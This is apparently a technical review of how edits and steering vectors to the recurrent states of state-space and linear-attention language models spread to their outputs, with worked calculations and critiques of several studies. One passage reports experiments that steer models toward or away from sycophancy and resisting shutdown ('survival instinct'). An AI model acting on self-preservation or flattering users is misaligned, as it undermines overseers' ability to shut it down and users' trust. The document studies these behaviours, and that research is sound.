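The forecast is exact for an edit of any size and takes little compute. A head in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has a dimension of 128, so the forecast only updates a vector of 128 numbers, using keys and gates recorded in the unchanged run.

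The same subtraction works for Kimi Delta Attention, a close relative. *STEPQuant* (2026) writes the Kimi Delta Attention update in the same form. Its decay can differ between coordinates of the address, so decay alone can change the address's direction as well as its length.

### From the state to a logit

Young's formula extends the forecast to the model's output but leaves out the erasure by later keys:

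```
change in a token's logit  ≈  ε × (α_{s+1} … α_t) × (w · q_t) × (W_O p · u)
```

Here W_O is the matrix that carries the head's output into the residual stream, and u is the token's output embedding. The model computes the token's logit by comparing u with the final residual stream. The edit affects this logit if the forget gates have preserved the edit, the query matches its address, and its content points towards u.

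The equations printed in *WriteSAE* need two corrections before they give this result. Appendix A puts the key on the left side of the state matrix in the layer's update, as *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) does, but on the right in the added matrix and the reading step, as Yang and colleagues do. As printed, the equations would make later keys erase the edit's content instead of its address. The final formula is correct if the key is on the right throughout, as it is in the equations here.

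The printed formula also multiplies p directly by u. This is impossible in Qwen3.5-4B, where a head's content has 128 numbers and an output embedding has 2,560. The formula omits the matrix W_O, which has to come between them, though Young includes it when choosing directions for steering.

Take an edit of size 0.3 that decays by a factor of 0.98 at each of 20 tokens. If the query match is 0.5 and the output match is 2, the predicted change is

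```
0.3 × 0.98²⁰ × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 0.20
```

This would make the token about 22% more likely relative to any token whose logit stayed the same.

### Erasure by later keys

Suppose one of those 20 tokens writes with β = 0.8 under a key equal to the edit's address. The write removes 80% of the edit, so the logit changes by only about 0.04. The formula still predicts 0.20 because the product of forget gates does not include the later tokens' keys.

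A key that only partly matches the address can even reverse the effect. After one such write, and apart from decay, the query match becomes

```
w · q − β (w · k)(k · q)
```

Let the address be (1, 0), the query (0.5, 0.87) and the later key (0.8, 0.6). The original match is 0.5, as before. With β = 0.8, the later write removes most of the address's component along the later key, and the remainder points slightly away from the query. The match falls to about −0.09, and the logit falls by about 0.04 instead of rising by 0.20.

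Young argues that erasure is usually small because the addresses studied match the keys at only a few tokens in a prompt. That may be right for those addresses, but it need not hold for others. *Muir* (2026), which analyses a successor to Gated DeltaNet, points out that keys pass through a SiLU activation before the layer scales them. SiLU suppresses negative values, so most of a key's length lies in a few channels. Two keys that use the same channels will overlap, even if their tokens are barely related. If a later key has an overlap of 0.3 with the address and β is 0.8, the write removes about 7% of what a perfectly matched query would read, about as much as three or four tokens of decay at 0.98.

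In Gated DeltaNet, β controls both erasing and writing, so a token that writes strongly under a key also erases strongly under it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give their successor layer separate erase and write gates, each with its own value for every channel. A later token can then write under the edit's key without erasing the edit. A forecast for that layer must therefore use the erase gates instead of β.

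Erasure is still easy to predict for fixed text, because the update for w_t above includes it exactly and takes one small calculation per token.

### What happens after the head is read

The layer normalises the head's output and multiplies it by an output gate before applying W_O, but the formula omits both steps. If an edit doubles the head's output without changing its direction, the formula could predict a large effect even though dividing by the root mean square removes the change completely.

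The layers above the edited one can then amplify the change, cancel it or turn it towards different tokens. Most of Young's main tests edit a head in layer 9, counting from 0. *Qwen3.5 0.8B*, a page for a converted copy of the model used in those tests, lists 18 recurrent layers and 6 attention layers, so 14 layers lie above the edit.

Young's derivation first represents the upper layers' effects as a Jacobian from the head's output to the final residual stream. It then replaces the Jacobian with a single number and combines that number with the product of forget gates into a factor called G. The replacement assumes that the upper layers rescale the edit's content but don't change which tokens it favours. Young estimates G by least squares from measured responses.

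*WriteSAE* also traces three edits through the upper layers and reports that a particular later head reads each one. But it lists one of the three heads in layer 5, which is below the edited layer and cannot receive the change while the text is fixed, so this part of the account needs checking.

Some of the missing steps can be calculated instead of fitted. *DeltaTrace* (2026) compares two runs and passes each contribution back through the output gate, the normalisation and all the memory updates in between. Where two changing quantities are multiplied, it weights each change by the other quantity's average over the two runs. If a gate and a signal both rise from 1 to 2, their product rises by 3, and the method assigns 1.5 to each. This split accounts for the whole change, but it requires both runs, so the method can only explain an effect afterwards, not forecast it.

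### Tests of the forecast

The main tool in *WriteSAE* is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each state as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. The dictionary for a head has 2,048 patterns. In the Gated DeltaNet version, each pattern is a rank-one matrix, like the layer's own writes.

In the main test of the formula, Young added 50 of these patterns to one head's state at four sizes, with 500 prompts for each combination. The median R², the share of variation in the measured logit changes that the formula accounts for, was 0.98, and all 200 values were above 0.95.

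This is weaker as a forecast than it looks because G was fitted. Appendix A first describes G as one fitted number for each combination of prompt, pattern and output token, but later describes it as independent of the output token. Either way, the formula did not predict how strongly a given prompt would transmit the edit, which is the hardest part. The formula also fit well only for the few tokens with the largest changes. R² fell to about 0.05 by the fiftieth-ranked token, so the formula would be little help in finding side effects on other words.

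In a second test, which did not fit a factor for each prompt, Young computed the content that should raise each target token's logit the most, W_Oᵀ u, and wrote it into the state at one position. The logit rose in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, so the forecast usually had the right sign, but the predicted sizes were poor. Their correlation with the measured sizes was only 0.16, and R² was −0.06, slightly worse than predicting the average change every time. The median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.08, close to the ideal value of 1, but this means only that overestimates and underestimates were about equally common.

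The same pattern can also affect the output at some positions and not at others. Young deleted the write at 150 positions where the model's own state contained a certain pattern, and the probability of the token that this pattern promotes fell by about 11% at the median. Adding the pattern at 150 positions where it was absent had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

### Replacing one write

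In another test, which doesn't use the logit formula, Young checked whether the learned patterns can replace the model's real writes. At a position where a pattern is active, Young replaced the write with the pattern and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the unchanged run. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in three layers, replacing the write kept the probabilities closer to those of the unchanged run than deleting it did.

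Doing better than deletion is a low standard, though. In a further analysis of 79 patterns, replacing the write with its pattern still changed the model's most likely next token about 40% of the time at the median, compared with 63–70% for deleting the write. A pattern therefore preserves much of a write's effect, but often not enough to keep the prediction the same.

The dictionary is also unstable. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the patterns closely matched one in the first dictionary, so a forecast for a particular pattern can't be looked up in another dictionary. But the broad division into patterns that resemble real writes and patterns that don't was stable.

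### Steering by writing into the state

If the formula gives the right sign, it can be used to choose what to write. Young picked target tokens and wrote content chosen with the formula at three consecutive positions, with three times the strength of the model's own writes. The model then generated 20 tokens, taking the most likely one at each step. A trial succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in those tokens.

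Over all 1,200 trials, the edit raised success from 8.3% to 25%. For targets that the unedited model ranked between 100th and 1,000th, success rose from 33.3% to 100% of 300 trials. The other three groups of targets, all ranked about 17,000th or lower before the edit, never appeared, with or without it. The edit moved these targets up by thousands of ranks, but greedy generation outputs only the top-ranked token.

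The 300 trials are also not fully independent, because they come from 30 prompts, each edited at five places, and a prompt's unedited continuation is the same whichever place is chosen. A success rate of exactly one third without the edit would be unsurprising if whole groups of trials succeeded or failed together.

Stronger edits did not always work better. At 1.5 times the strength of a normal write, the success rate was 66.7% for the middle group and 16.7% overall. At six times, overall success fell back to 16.7%. The formula does not predict this decline, because its forecast is proportional to the size of the edit.

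Young calls this the first steering of this kind in a state-space or hybrid recurrent layer. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues had already steered RWKV-v5, a purely recurrent model, by adding a vector to its state.

### Where the method failed

Young reports several failures on other models, and they limit the result considerably.

| Model | R² of the logit formula | Replacement beats deletion | Steering during generation |
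|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 0.98, with G fitted | 92.4% | Works for moderately likely tokens |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | −0.05 | 48% | Fewer line breaks in one test, no effect in another |
| Mamba-2, 370M | −0.07 | 88.1% | No effect in 3,600 trials |
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | – | 48.3% | – |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | – | 45.3% | – |

In the larger Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, replacing a write was no better than deleting it. The autoencoder reconstructed this model's states more accurately than the smaller model's, so poor training does not explain the result. Young suggests that reconstructing a state and matching the direction of a single write become different goals in larger models.

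Steering the larger model gave mixed results. In layer 9, Young strengthened the ten patterns per head that were most active at sentence boundaries, and the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Strengthening a random pattern did not have this effect. But one might have expected boundary patterns to add line breaks, and Young didn't use the logit formula to predict the result. Strengthening patterns linked to proper nouns in layer 12 left the rate of capitalised words essentially unchanged.

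The failure in Mamba-2 is harder to explain. Its state only decays and receives new writes, so a forecast that ignores erasure should work better for it than for Gated DeltaNet. Young says that the gate factor G has a different form in Mamba-2. The cause may also be something that happens after the state is read, in the output gate, the normalisation or the higher layers.

The edits may also have had the wrong shape. *WriteSAE* treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal, but Yang and colleagues give it as the product of a value and a key, which is a rank-one matrix like Gated DeltaNet's. If the diagonal form misrepresents the write, the failure is weak evidence about whether this kind of forecast can work in Mamba-2.

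Other work suggests that Mamba-2's state can influence the model's output. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) edited the state and the residual stream together to make models report a chosen concept. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the target entered the five most likely next tokens in 333 of 335 trials, and editing only the state also produced the effect. Reaching the top five is easier than appearing in the generated text, and the study did not test Young's formula. No independent group seems to have repeated the *WriteSAE* experiments, although Young has released the code and the trained autoencoders.

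DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also failed the replacement test. Young argues that DeltaNet failed because its state doesn't decay and so reflects the whole text so far, which means a pattern learned from the state describes that history better than it describes the latest write. According to the paper's discussion, the patterns beat deletion for RWKV-7, but the paper's own figure of 45.3% shows the opposite.

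### Changing how strongly the model writes

An experimenter can also change β, the strength of the model's own write, without changing the content written. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) does this to make models less sycophantic and less stubborn. It lowers β at some prompt tokens and raises it at others, but does not alter the gates during generation, so the effect reaches the answer through the altered state.

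The derivation above covers this kind of edit too. Changing β_t to β'_t changes the state by

```
(β'_t − β_t)(v_t − r_t) k_tᵀ
```

This is a rank-one matrix whose address is the current key and whose content is the gap between the new value and the stored one. In the earlier example, the stored value had decayed to 9 and the new value was 4, so lowering β from 0.8 to 0.4 leaves 7 in memory instead of 5. If the memory had already held 4, changing β would have had no effect. *Muir* proves a related result, that the separate erase gate in Gated DeltaNet-2 barely affects the state in channels where the key is inactive or the memory is empty.

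Separate forecasts for several such changes can't be added together, as with repeated rescaling of a Mamba state. Suppose the next token has the same key, no decay, a value of 4 and an unedited β of 0.8. The unedited run ends at 4.2. Halving only the first β gives 4.6, and so does halving only the second, so adding the two effects predicts 5.0. Halving both actually gives 5.8. Stepping through the update with the recorded keys, values and forget gates gives exactly 5.8 for this layer. But if the same intervention also changes β in the layers above, their keys and values will no longer match the recorded ones.

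## What does steering do in recurrent models?

*WriteSAE* uses the model's weights to compute what to write into the state, but most steering vectors come from examples. The experimenter records activations while a model shows some behaviour and while it doesn't, then takes the difference. This gives a direction but doesn't predict how large the effect will be, how long it will last or what else it will change, so researchers have mostly had to steer the model to find out.

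### Adding a vector to the stream or to the state

Paulo and colleagues ran an early test in 2024, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and resisting shutdown ("survival instinct"). Each question had two versions, one ending with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and one ending with the other letter. The researchers averaged the residual stream at the final letter over the matching versions and subtracted the average over the others. They computed a state vector from the recurrent state in the same way. They then steered the model with each vector, usually scaled by a factor between −3 and 3, and measured how much the probability of the behaviour changed.

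Paulo and colleagues steered two recurrent models, Mamba-2.8b and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5. They compared Mamba with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and fine-tuned all three models on the same chat data. Steering the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. These maxima are for different behaviours, survival instinct in Mamba and hallucination in BTLM, so they don't show how much harder Mamba is to steer on any particular one. Paulo and colleagues had expected a compressed state to make a model easier to steer, but these results don't support that. Steering barely changed some behaviours, such as sycophancy, in either Mamba or BTLM.

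RWKV-v5 also responded less than Llama 2, the transformer used for comparison, but more regularly. Positive and negative factors had consistent effects across its layers, whereas Llama 2's larger responses did not always grow with the factor. This regularity makes RWKV-v5's responses more useful for forecasting, even though they are smaller.

State vectors worked in both recurrent models. In free generation, a vector contrasting text messages with novels made RWKV-v5 write a short, chatty message at a steering factor of 1 and just "U ok?" at a factor of 2. These are single samples, but they fit the expectation that stronger steering makes the style more extreme.

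### Why two vectors do less than their sum

Steering the residual stream and the state together changed behaviour slightly more than steering either alone, but by less than the sum of the separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest this may be because steering the residual stream already alters the state. They didn't test this explanation, but part of it follows from how they built the vectors.

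The two versions of a question differ only in the final letter, so the state just before that letter is the same in both. The state vector therefore contains only what the letter caused each layer to write or erase. In Mamba, the letter affects a layer's state through the layer's input, which comes from the residual stream. Adding the residual vector below that layer should make the layer write something similar to the state vector, so the two interventions probably overlap.

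Besides overlap, the shortfall requires something nonlinear after the state that limits the combined change, such as normalisation, the gates' response or the conversion of logits to probabilities. If everything after the state were linear, adding the same vector twice would have twice the effect, even though the two additions overlap completely.

The last of these is easy to check. Suppose each vector alone raises a probability from 0.8 to 0.9. If their effects on the logits add, the two together raise it to 0.95, a gain of 0.15, while the separate gains sum to 0.20. But if each alone raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the two together raise it to 0.36, a gain of 0.26, which is more than the same sum of 0.20. Converting logits to probabilities therefore produces a shortfall when the behaviour is already likely and an excess when it is unlikely. Since the shortfall appeared for every behaviour,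 the conversion is probably not the whole explanation.

The way results are reported could also make the combined effect fall short of the sum of the separate effects. For residual steering, Paulo and colleagues report the effect in whichever layer responds most. Suppose the residual vector shifts a probability by 0.10 in layer 30 and 0.04 in layer 34, and the state vector shifts it by 0.04 in layer 30 and 0.10 in layer 34. Even if the effects add perfectly within each layer, the combined shift is 0.14 in either layer, while the two best separate results add up to 0.20. If the comparison used the best layer for each result, some of the shortfall may be an artefact.

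In Mamba, adding the second vector slightly reduced the effect on survival instinct. A ceiling on the effect would flatten the response without reversing it, so the two vectors seem to interfere here. Paulo and colleagues describe the response for this behaviour as very irregular.

A direct test would add the residual vector while holding every layer's state at its unsteered values, much as Sharma and colleagues blocked the state-space output in their patching experiments. It would then add the state vector as well. If the overlap in the state causes the shortfall, the effects should now add up, and if they still fall short, something else is the cause. Measuring logits in a single fixed layer would remove the other two complications.

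### Multiplying most of a layer by five

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (ICML 2026) rescales activations instead of adding a vector. It reports that this improved accuracy by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without tuning for any of them.

The method first chooses a layer by splitting the model's weights into many small components and measuring, as an entropy, how evenly each layer uses them. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, the entropy was 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.04 in layers 0 to 18 and 0.92 in layer 21. Ablation in layer 20 also changed the output far more than ablation in either neighbouring layer. The paper interprets this as a bottleneck, where varied information has to pass through few parameters.

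The paper next defines "activation subspaces". The method averages the hidden-attention matrix over channels and then over output tokens, which gives each input token a weight. It rescales these weights to lie between 0 and 1, then takes the weighted sum of the layer's hidden states over the text to get a single vector. The 768 subspaces the paper later counts seem to be this vector's coordinates, since 768 is also the model's width.

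The method selects the subspaces that vary most across sample text, called "delta-sensitive" after the step size Δ. Of the 768 subspaces, 668 pass this selection. The final step zeroes each of these in turn to measure the effect on next-token accuracy. The method then multiplies by 5 the 435 whose removal lowered accuracy by at least 2%, and by 2 another 155 whose removal had little effect either way. The intervention therefore enlarges 590 coordinates, or 77% of the layer, which is closer to amplifying the whole layer than to amplifying a small part of it.

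The factors of 5 and 2 came from a search between 0.1 and 100 for the best performance on the Pile, a large text dataset. The benchmarks were separate from the Pile, so the search did not fit the factors to them. However, the comparisons with other layers and coordinates reused the same strength, which may have been wrong for those targets.

Those comparisons also raise doubts about the gain itself. On IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, the unsteered model scored 72.5%. Steering the chosen coordinates in layer 20 gave the same score, while steering other layers gave 59–69% and steering random coordinates in layer 20 gave 67%. This suggests that the rescaling is harmless in layer 20 rather than helpful. Yet elsewhere the paper reports a 17.5% improvement on the same benchmark. It calls this the largest of the six improvements but gives an average of 23.32%. An average can't exceed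 the largest value, so these figures must be in different units or contain an error. Steering the "high-variance" coordinates in the comparison gave only 33.5%, and it is unclear how they differ from the delta-sensitive ones, which the method also selects by variance.

Even a solid gain in accuracy would not show how the change spread. The scaling presumably acts on what the layer reads out of its state, not on the stored state. If a mode keeps 90% of its value per token, multiplying the stored value by 5 at every token would make it grow 4.5-fold each time, to more than three million times its original size within ten tokens. Scaling only the readout leaves layer 20's own memory unchanged, so the effect can reach later tokens only through layers 21 to 23. One could test this by holding the states of those three layers at their unsteered values and checking whether the gain disappears.

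The paper also describes a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which was trained from scratch and scores better. Stable-Mamba combines several changes, so its better scores don't confirm that this bottleneck was the problem.

### Changing only the starting state

A recurrent layer normally starts each text with an empty state. In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) replaced that empty state with a learned one in every recurrent layer and left the weights unchanged. The main model was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. The intervention happens once, before the first token, so the results show how far an early change can reach.

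Training used about 48 correct solutions to programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. On 84 other HumanEval problems, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from about 49% to 72%, a gain of 23.6 percentage points averaged over ten training runs. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, raised the share by 12.7 points. In Falcon-H1, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, training the starting state raised the share from 40.5% to 71.8%, about as much as LoRA did.

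The starting state fades over the prompt like any other edit to a Gated DeltaNet state, as it decays and later keys erase it. If we record the gates and keys from an ordinary run, we can predict exactly what remains in the lowest recurrent layer. The prediction is only approximate for the other 23 recurrent layers, because their inputs change when the layers below them also start from new states.

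The effect on the model's predictions fades too. Young ran the model on the same prompts with the learned and the empty starting states and compared the next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. By the end of the prompt, the ratio had fallen to 0.03%. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, so if the ratio compares the end of the prompt with its beginning, about 1.7% of the original logit change would remain.

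Yet this small remainder seems to have large effects. In one training run, the learned state corrected 27 solutions, 23 of which differed from the original answer at the first character. Young's explanation is that the starting state changes the opening of the answer, and the generated text then amplifies the difference.

The amplification explains how a small change can grow, but not why it so often altered the first character. If the divergence started at 10 nats, it would be 0.003 nats at the end of the prompt, which can shift at most about 4% of the total probability between tokens. The most likely token could then change only if the top two had been within about 8 percentage points of each other. Either the top two were that close on many prompts, or the changes on some prompts were larger than the ratio suggests.

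The learned state didn't help with writing database queries, which Young suggests is because they nearly always begin the same way. This fits the idea that the opening matters. The 9-billion-parameter model improved even more, from 32.1% to 76.1%. Young attributes its low starting score to switching off the model's written reasoning, so the learned state may have restored an ability that this setting had suppressed.

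The attention layers also carry the change to later tokens, so the measured divergence doesn't isolate the decay of the recurrent state.

Adding a learned matrix to the state at every token gained 27.1 points, while changing only the starting state gained 23.5 in the same set of runs, or 87% as much. In a fixed linear layer that forgets quickly, we would expect constant steering to have a much larger effect than a single initial change by the end of a long prompt. The small gap is further evidence that the benefit depends more on how the answer begins than on a change that persists in the state.

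### Steering that responds to the model's predictions

The steering vectors described so far were fixed before the run. In *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026) instead use the model's current predictions to determine the steering vector. Their models solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating a vector for every square of the board. The results may not carry over to language models because the models tested are small and their recurrence runs over computation steps rather than words.

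At each step, the method reads out a probability distribution for every empty square. It then pushes the vectors of two squares apart with a strength of 1 minus the overlap of their distributions. If one square is 90% likely to be a 3 and 10% likely to be a 7, and the other has the reverse probabilities, the overlap is 0.18 and the strength is 0.82. If both are 90% likely to be a 3, the strength is 0.18. A gate weakens the push as the model's predictions for all the squares become more certain.

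Any disturbance might free a stuck model, so an improvement over no steering doesn't show that the direction of the push matters. Kamiya and colleagues therefore also tried random pushes of the same size, in runs four times as long.

| Model and puzzle | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Advantage over random pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN, Sudoku | 85.1% | 91.5% | 8.3 points |
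| AKOrN, maze | 74.2% | 77.0% | Not clear |
| ItrSA++, Sudoku | 78.0% | 78.6% | Not clear |
| ItrSA++, maze | 81.3% | 85.1% | 4.1 points |
| TRM, Sudoku | 68.4% | 74.2% | 11.1 points |
| TRM, maze | 92.0% | 91.9% | Not clear |

Feedback clearly beat no steering in four of the six cases, but clearly beat random pushes in only three. For AKOrN on mazes, any push of that size might produce the gain, or the test on 500 puzzles may have been too small to detect a difference between feedback and random pushes.

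A second control also suggests that the push's direction matters. Kamiya and colleagues removed the part of the push that separates squares with different correct values, then compared the remainder with the full push scaled down to the same size. Without this part, the share of Sudoku puzzles solved was 2.3 to 3.3 points lower. On mazes, it was 8.9 points lower for AKOrN and 11 points lower for ItrSA++, with no clear difference for TRM.

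Feedback based on the model's predictions matters most after the model has found a solution. AKOrN reached a correct maze solution about as often with a constant push between all empty squares (1,590 of 2,000 attempts) as with feedback (1,581). But it later lost the solution in 181 of those attempts with the constant push, compared with 49 with feedback. The feedback disturbs a finished solution less because it largely stops pushing apart squares that the model confidently assigns to the same class.

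This kind of steering is harder to forecast than steering with a fixed vector. As with repeated rescaling of a state, the combined effect of several pushes isn't the sum of their separate effects, and forecasting it requires simulating the feedback rule along with the model. Kamiya and colleagues report that they have no validated way to tell in advance whether feedback will help a new model or task. Settings that worked for their modified version of AKOrN lowered accuracy by 32 to 48 points when they transferred them unchanged to a reproduction of the original AKOrN.

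### Forecasting side effects before steering

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether measurements that require little compute can identify which vectors will steer a transformer with few side effects. It used 300 vectors from sparse autoencoder dictionaries for each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

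Duan added each vector to the residual stream at the last token of many texts and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is high if the logits move in a similar direction in every text. Collateral spread is the number of other dictionary features in a later layer that move noticeably. The main measure divides this number by the size of the effect on the logits. The predictors, which required no steering, included how closely a vector resembles others in the dictionary, how often its feature is active together with others, and how strongly the vector points towards particular output tokens.

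These predictors rest on a first-order forecast that a vector should disturb many later features if it overlaps with their gradients. Duan didn't compute these gradients, but used a regression to predict the observed side effects from measurements that need little compute. On features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was between 0.40 and 0.59 for stability and between 0.38 and 0.63 for the number of disturbed features. The forecasts can therefore help in choosing between vectors, but they leave much of the ranking unexplained.

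Duan then used the forecasts to choose new features and steered with them in new texts. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable and less disruptive than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia, they were more stable but not less disruptive. In Llama, they disturbed about a quarter fewer features per unit of effect but were not clearly more stable, and in Gemma they were only slightly less disruptive. The best single predictor also differed between models, so researchers would need to take steering measurements on a new model before relying on the forecast.

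A recurrent version would also have to predict side effects over time. Duan steers only the last token, so the measurements don't include effects on later tokens. The logit formula in *WriteSAE* predicts later effects in a recurrent layer, but it is little help in finding side effects.

The recurrence already contains some of the extra information needed. Suppose two steering vectors have the same effect at the current token, but one writes into a mode that keeps 50% of its value per token and the other into a mode that keeps 99%. With the gates held fixed, the response summed over all tokens is 2 times the original change for the first vector and 100 times for the second. A screen based only on the current token would rate the two vectors as equally clean.

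## Where does gating defeat linear forecasts?

The totals of 2 and 100 for the two steering vectors are right only if steering leaves the gates alone, and most interventions move at least some of them. Let a be a keep factor and h the old state in the unchanged run, and let the intervention change them by Δa and Δh. The kept part of the state then changes by

```
(a + Δa)(h + Δh) − a h  =  a Δh  +  Δa h  +  Δa Δh
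```

a Δh is the old gate times the change in the state, Δa h is the change in the gate times the old state, and Δa Δh is the product of the two changes. The frozen-gate forecast keeps only a Δh. The first-order forecast also keeps Δa h, but it estimates Δa from the gate's slope and drops Δa Δh.

For example, suppose a state starts at 1 and receives no new input, and a gate of σ(4) = 0.982 multiplies it at every step. Steering lowers the gate's input from 4 to 2 at every step, so the actual gate is σ(2) = 0.881.

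| Steps | Frozen-gate forecast | First-order forecast | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The frozen-gate forecast misses the steering entirely because the steering acts only on the gate. The first-order forecast does better at first, but by step 30 it is negative, which is impossible for a positive value that only shrinks.

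The first-order forecast of 0.53 at step 10 contains two errors that partly cancel. First, it relies on the slope of the sigmoid at 4, which is only 0.018, so it has the gate falling by 0.035 instead of 0.101. Second, it computes each step's loss as if the earlier steps had not already shrunk the value. Correcting only the first error gives −0.03, which is further from the true value of 0.28. Correcting only the second, by multiplying the gate values across steps, gives 0.58. Correcting both gives the true value.

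The same numbers apply to a Mamba mode. Mamba computes its step size as ln(1 + e^z), where z is a linear function of the layer's input. For a mode whose entry in A is −1, the keep factor is exactly σ(−z), so in the example the step size rises from 0.018 to 0.127.

### Small errors and closed gates

A gate error too small to notice at one token can compound into a large one over many. If the real keep factor is 0.5% lower than the forecast assumes at every token, the real value is about 5% below the forecast after 10 tokens and about 63% below it after 200.

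In Mamba, errors in the forecast step sizes add up from token to token. For a mode with entry −1, if the actual step is 0.01 larger than forecast at each of 100 tokens, the errors total 1 and the mode retains 37% of its forecast value. If the errors have independent random signs, their typical total is 0.1, and the forecast is off by about 10%.

To avoid this compounding, one can forecast the logarithm of what remains and convert back at the end. The resulting forecast can never go negative. In the worked example it is 0.58 at step 10, which is still twice the true value because the slope at the starting point poorly predicts how far the gate will move.

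That problem gets worse as a gate nears fully open or fully closed. The table shows the same gate, which starts at 0.982, under larger pushes.

| Change in the gate's input | Change predicted from the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| −2 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| −4 | −0.07 | −0.48 |
| −6 | −0.11 | −0.86 |

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez et al., 2025) gives the full Jacobians of a GRU and an LSTM, in which each gate's response is multiplied by that gate's slope. When the gates are saturated, these terms nearly vanish and the first-order forecast becomes the frozen-gate forecast. Agreement between the two forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is right, because they agree even when a large edit is about to move the saturated gates.

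### A later token that changes an earlier token's effect

The product term matters most when one intervention changes what is in the state and another changes how long the state keeps it. Song and colleagues isolate this case with three tokens and a single mode. The first token writes +1 or −1 to the state, and the other two write nothing. The second token has two versions that differ only in a part of the input that sets the step size. The third token is always the same, and the layer reads the state there.

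If the mode's other decay leaves 90% of the value, and the second token's step size is either 0.1 or 2, the output at the third token is:

| First token writes | Second token's step size 0.1 | Second token's step size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| −1 | −0.81 | −0.12 |

Switching the first token from −1 to +1 raises the output by 1.63 in one column and 0.24 in the other. If the two tokens' effects added, the rise would be the same in both. The difference of 1.39 comes from the second token multiplying the first token's later effect. An output gate can't produce this difference because it scales what the layer reads at the third token. That token is the same in every case, so the contributions of the first two would still add.

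In a run where the first token writes nothing and the second has a step size of 0.1, writing 1 at the first token raises the output by 0.81. Raising the second token's step size to 2 instead has no effect, because there is nothing in the state to erase. Doing both raises the output by only 0.12, although the separate effects add up to 0.81. Testing the interventions one at a time would not reveal that the second can cancel most of the first's effect. Similar interactions may contribute when two steering vectors have a smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

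Trained language models seem to use input-dependent control. Song and colleagues trained versions of their 370-million-parameter hybrid in which the step sizes and the write and read gates no longer depended on the input, and perplexity rose by 1.1 to 1.8 at every model size they exported. Some of that increase must come from the write and read gates' effects on their own tokens, so it doesn't measure only the interaction between tokens.

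### Gates that read the input and gates that read the state

In the three-token example, an edit to the state alone would still have an exact forecast, because the step sizes depend only on the input. *Where Should a Gate Look?* shows what a layer gains by giving this up. Its simplest version stores one number:

```
x_k = (1 − δ_k) x_{k−1} + δ_k u_k

input gate:  δ_k = σ(w u_k + b)
state gate:  δ_k = σ(w x_{k−1} + b)
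```

The task is to remember the token that follows a trigger and produce it when the trigger appears again. The study proves that a state gate with w = 1 and b = 0 can do this for any vocabulary size and text length. In the proof, each token is represented by a number chosen so that the first trigger opens the gate and storing the next token closes it.

In one example, the state starts at −10, the trigger is 10,000,000, the token to remember is −32 and the other tokens are near −31. At −10 the gate is open by only 0.000045, but the trigger is so large that it moves the state by 454, to 444. The gate is now fully open, so the next token replaces the state with −32. At −32 the gate is open by about 10⁻¹⁴, so when the trigger returns, it moves the state by less than 0.000001.

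If we edit the starting state from −10 to −20, the gate is so nearly closed that the first trigger adds only 0.02, and the layer does not store the token after it. The state ends near −20 instead of −32, so the layer gives the wrong answer. Both linear forecasts predict that the edit has no effect on the final state, because in the unedited run the gate was fully open at the second token and erased the earlier state. They would be right for a small enough edit.

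An input gate doesn't have this weakness, but the study proves that it can't solve the task either. Even with three possible tokens and texts of length five, no model with a one-number state of the form x_k = a(u_k) x_{k−1} + b(u_k), with a between −1 and 1, always succeeds. For a given text, each update is linear in the previous state, which makes the effects of state edits predictable but also rules out a solution.

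The study also trained larger versions, with eight modes per channel. The figures are average test accuracies over three runs, without the bias b.

| What the gate reads | Recalling the token after a trigger | Copying five scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 26.7% |
| State | 83.6% | 9.0% |
| Both | 99.6% | 88.1% |

The input gate suits copying because whether to store a token depends mostly on the token itself. Adding a bias raised all three copying scores, to 76.5%, 27.5% and 97.2%, but cut the state gate's recall score to 32.7%. That drop seems to be a training problem, since adding the bias to an already trained model gave a recall score of 99.4%.

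These results come from bare recurrent layers on synthetic tasks. Mamba's convolution helps it with this sort of recall, so the gap in complete models is probably smaller. Still, the gate that depends on both the input and the state worked best on both tasks, and a designer who adopts it can no longer forecast exactly how a state edit will spread.

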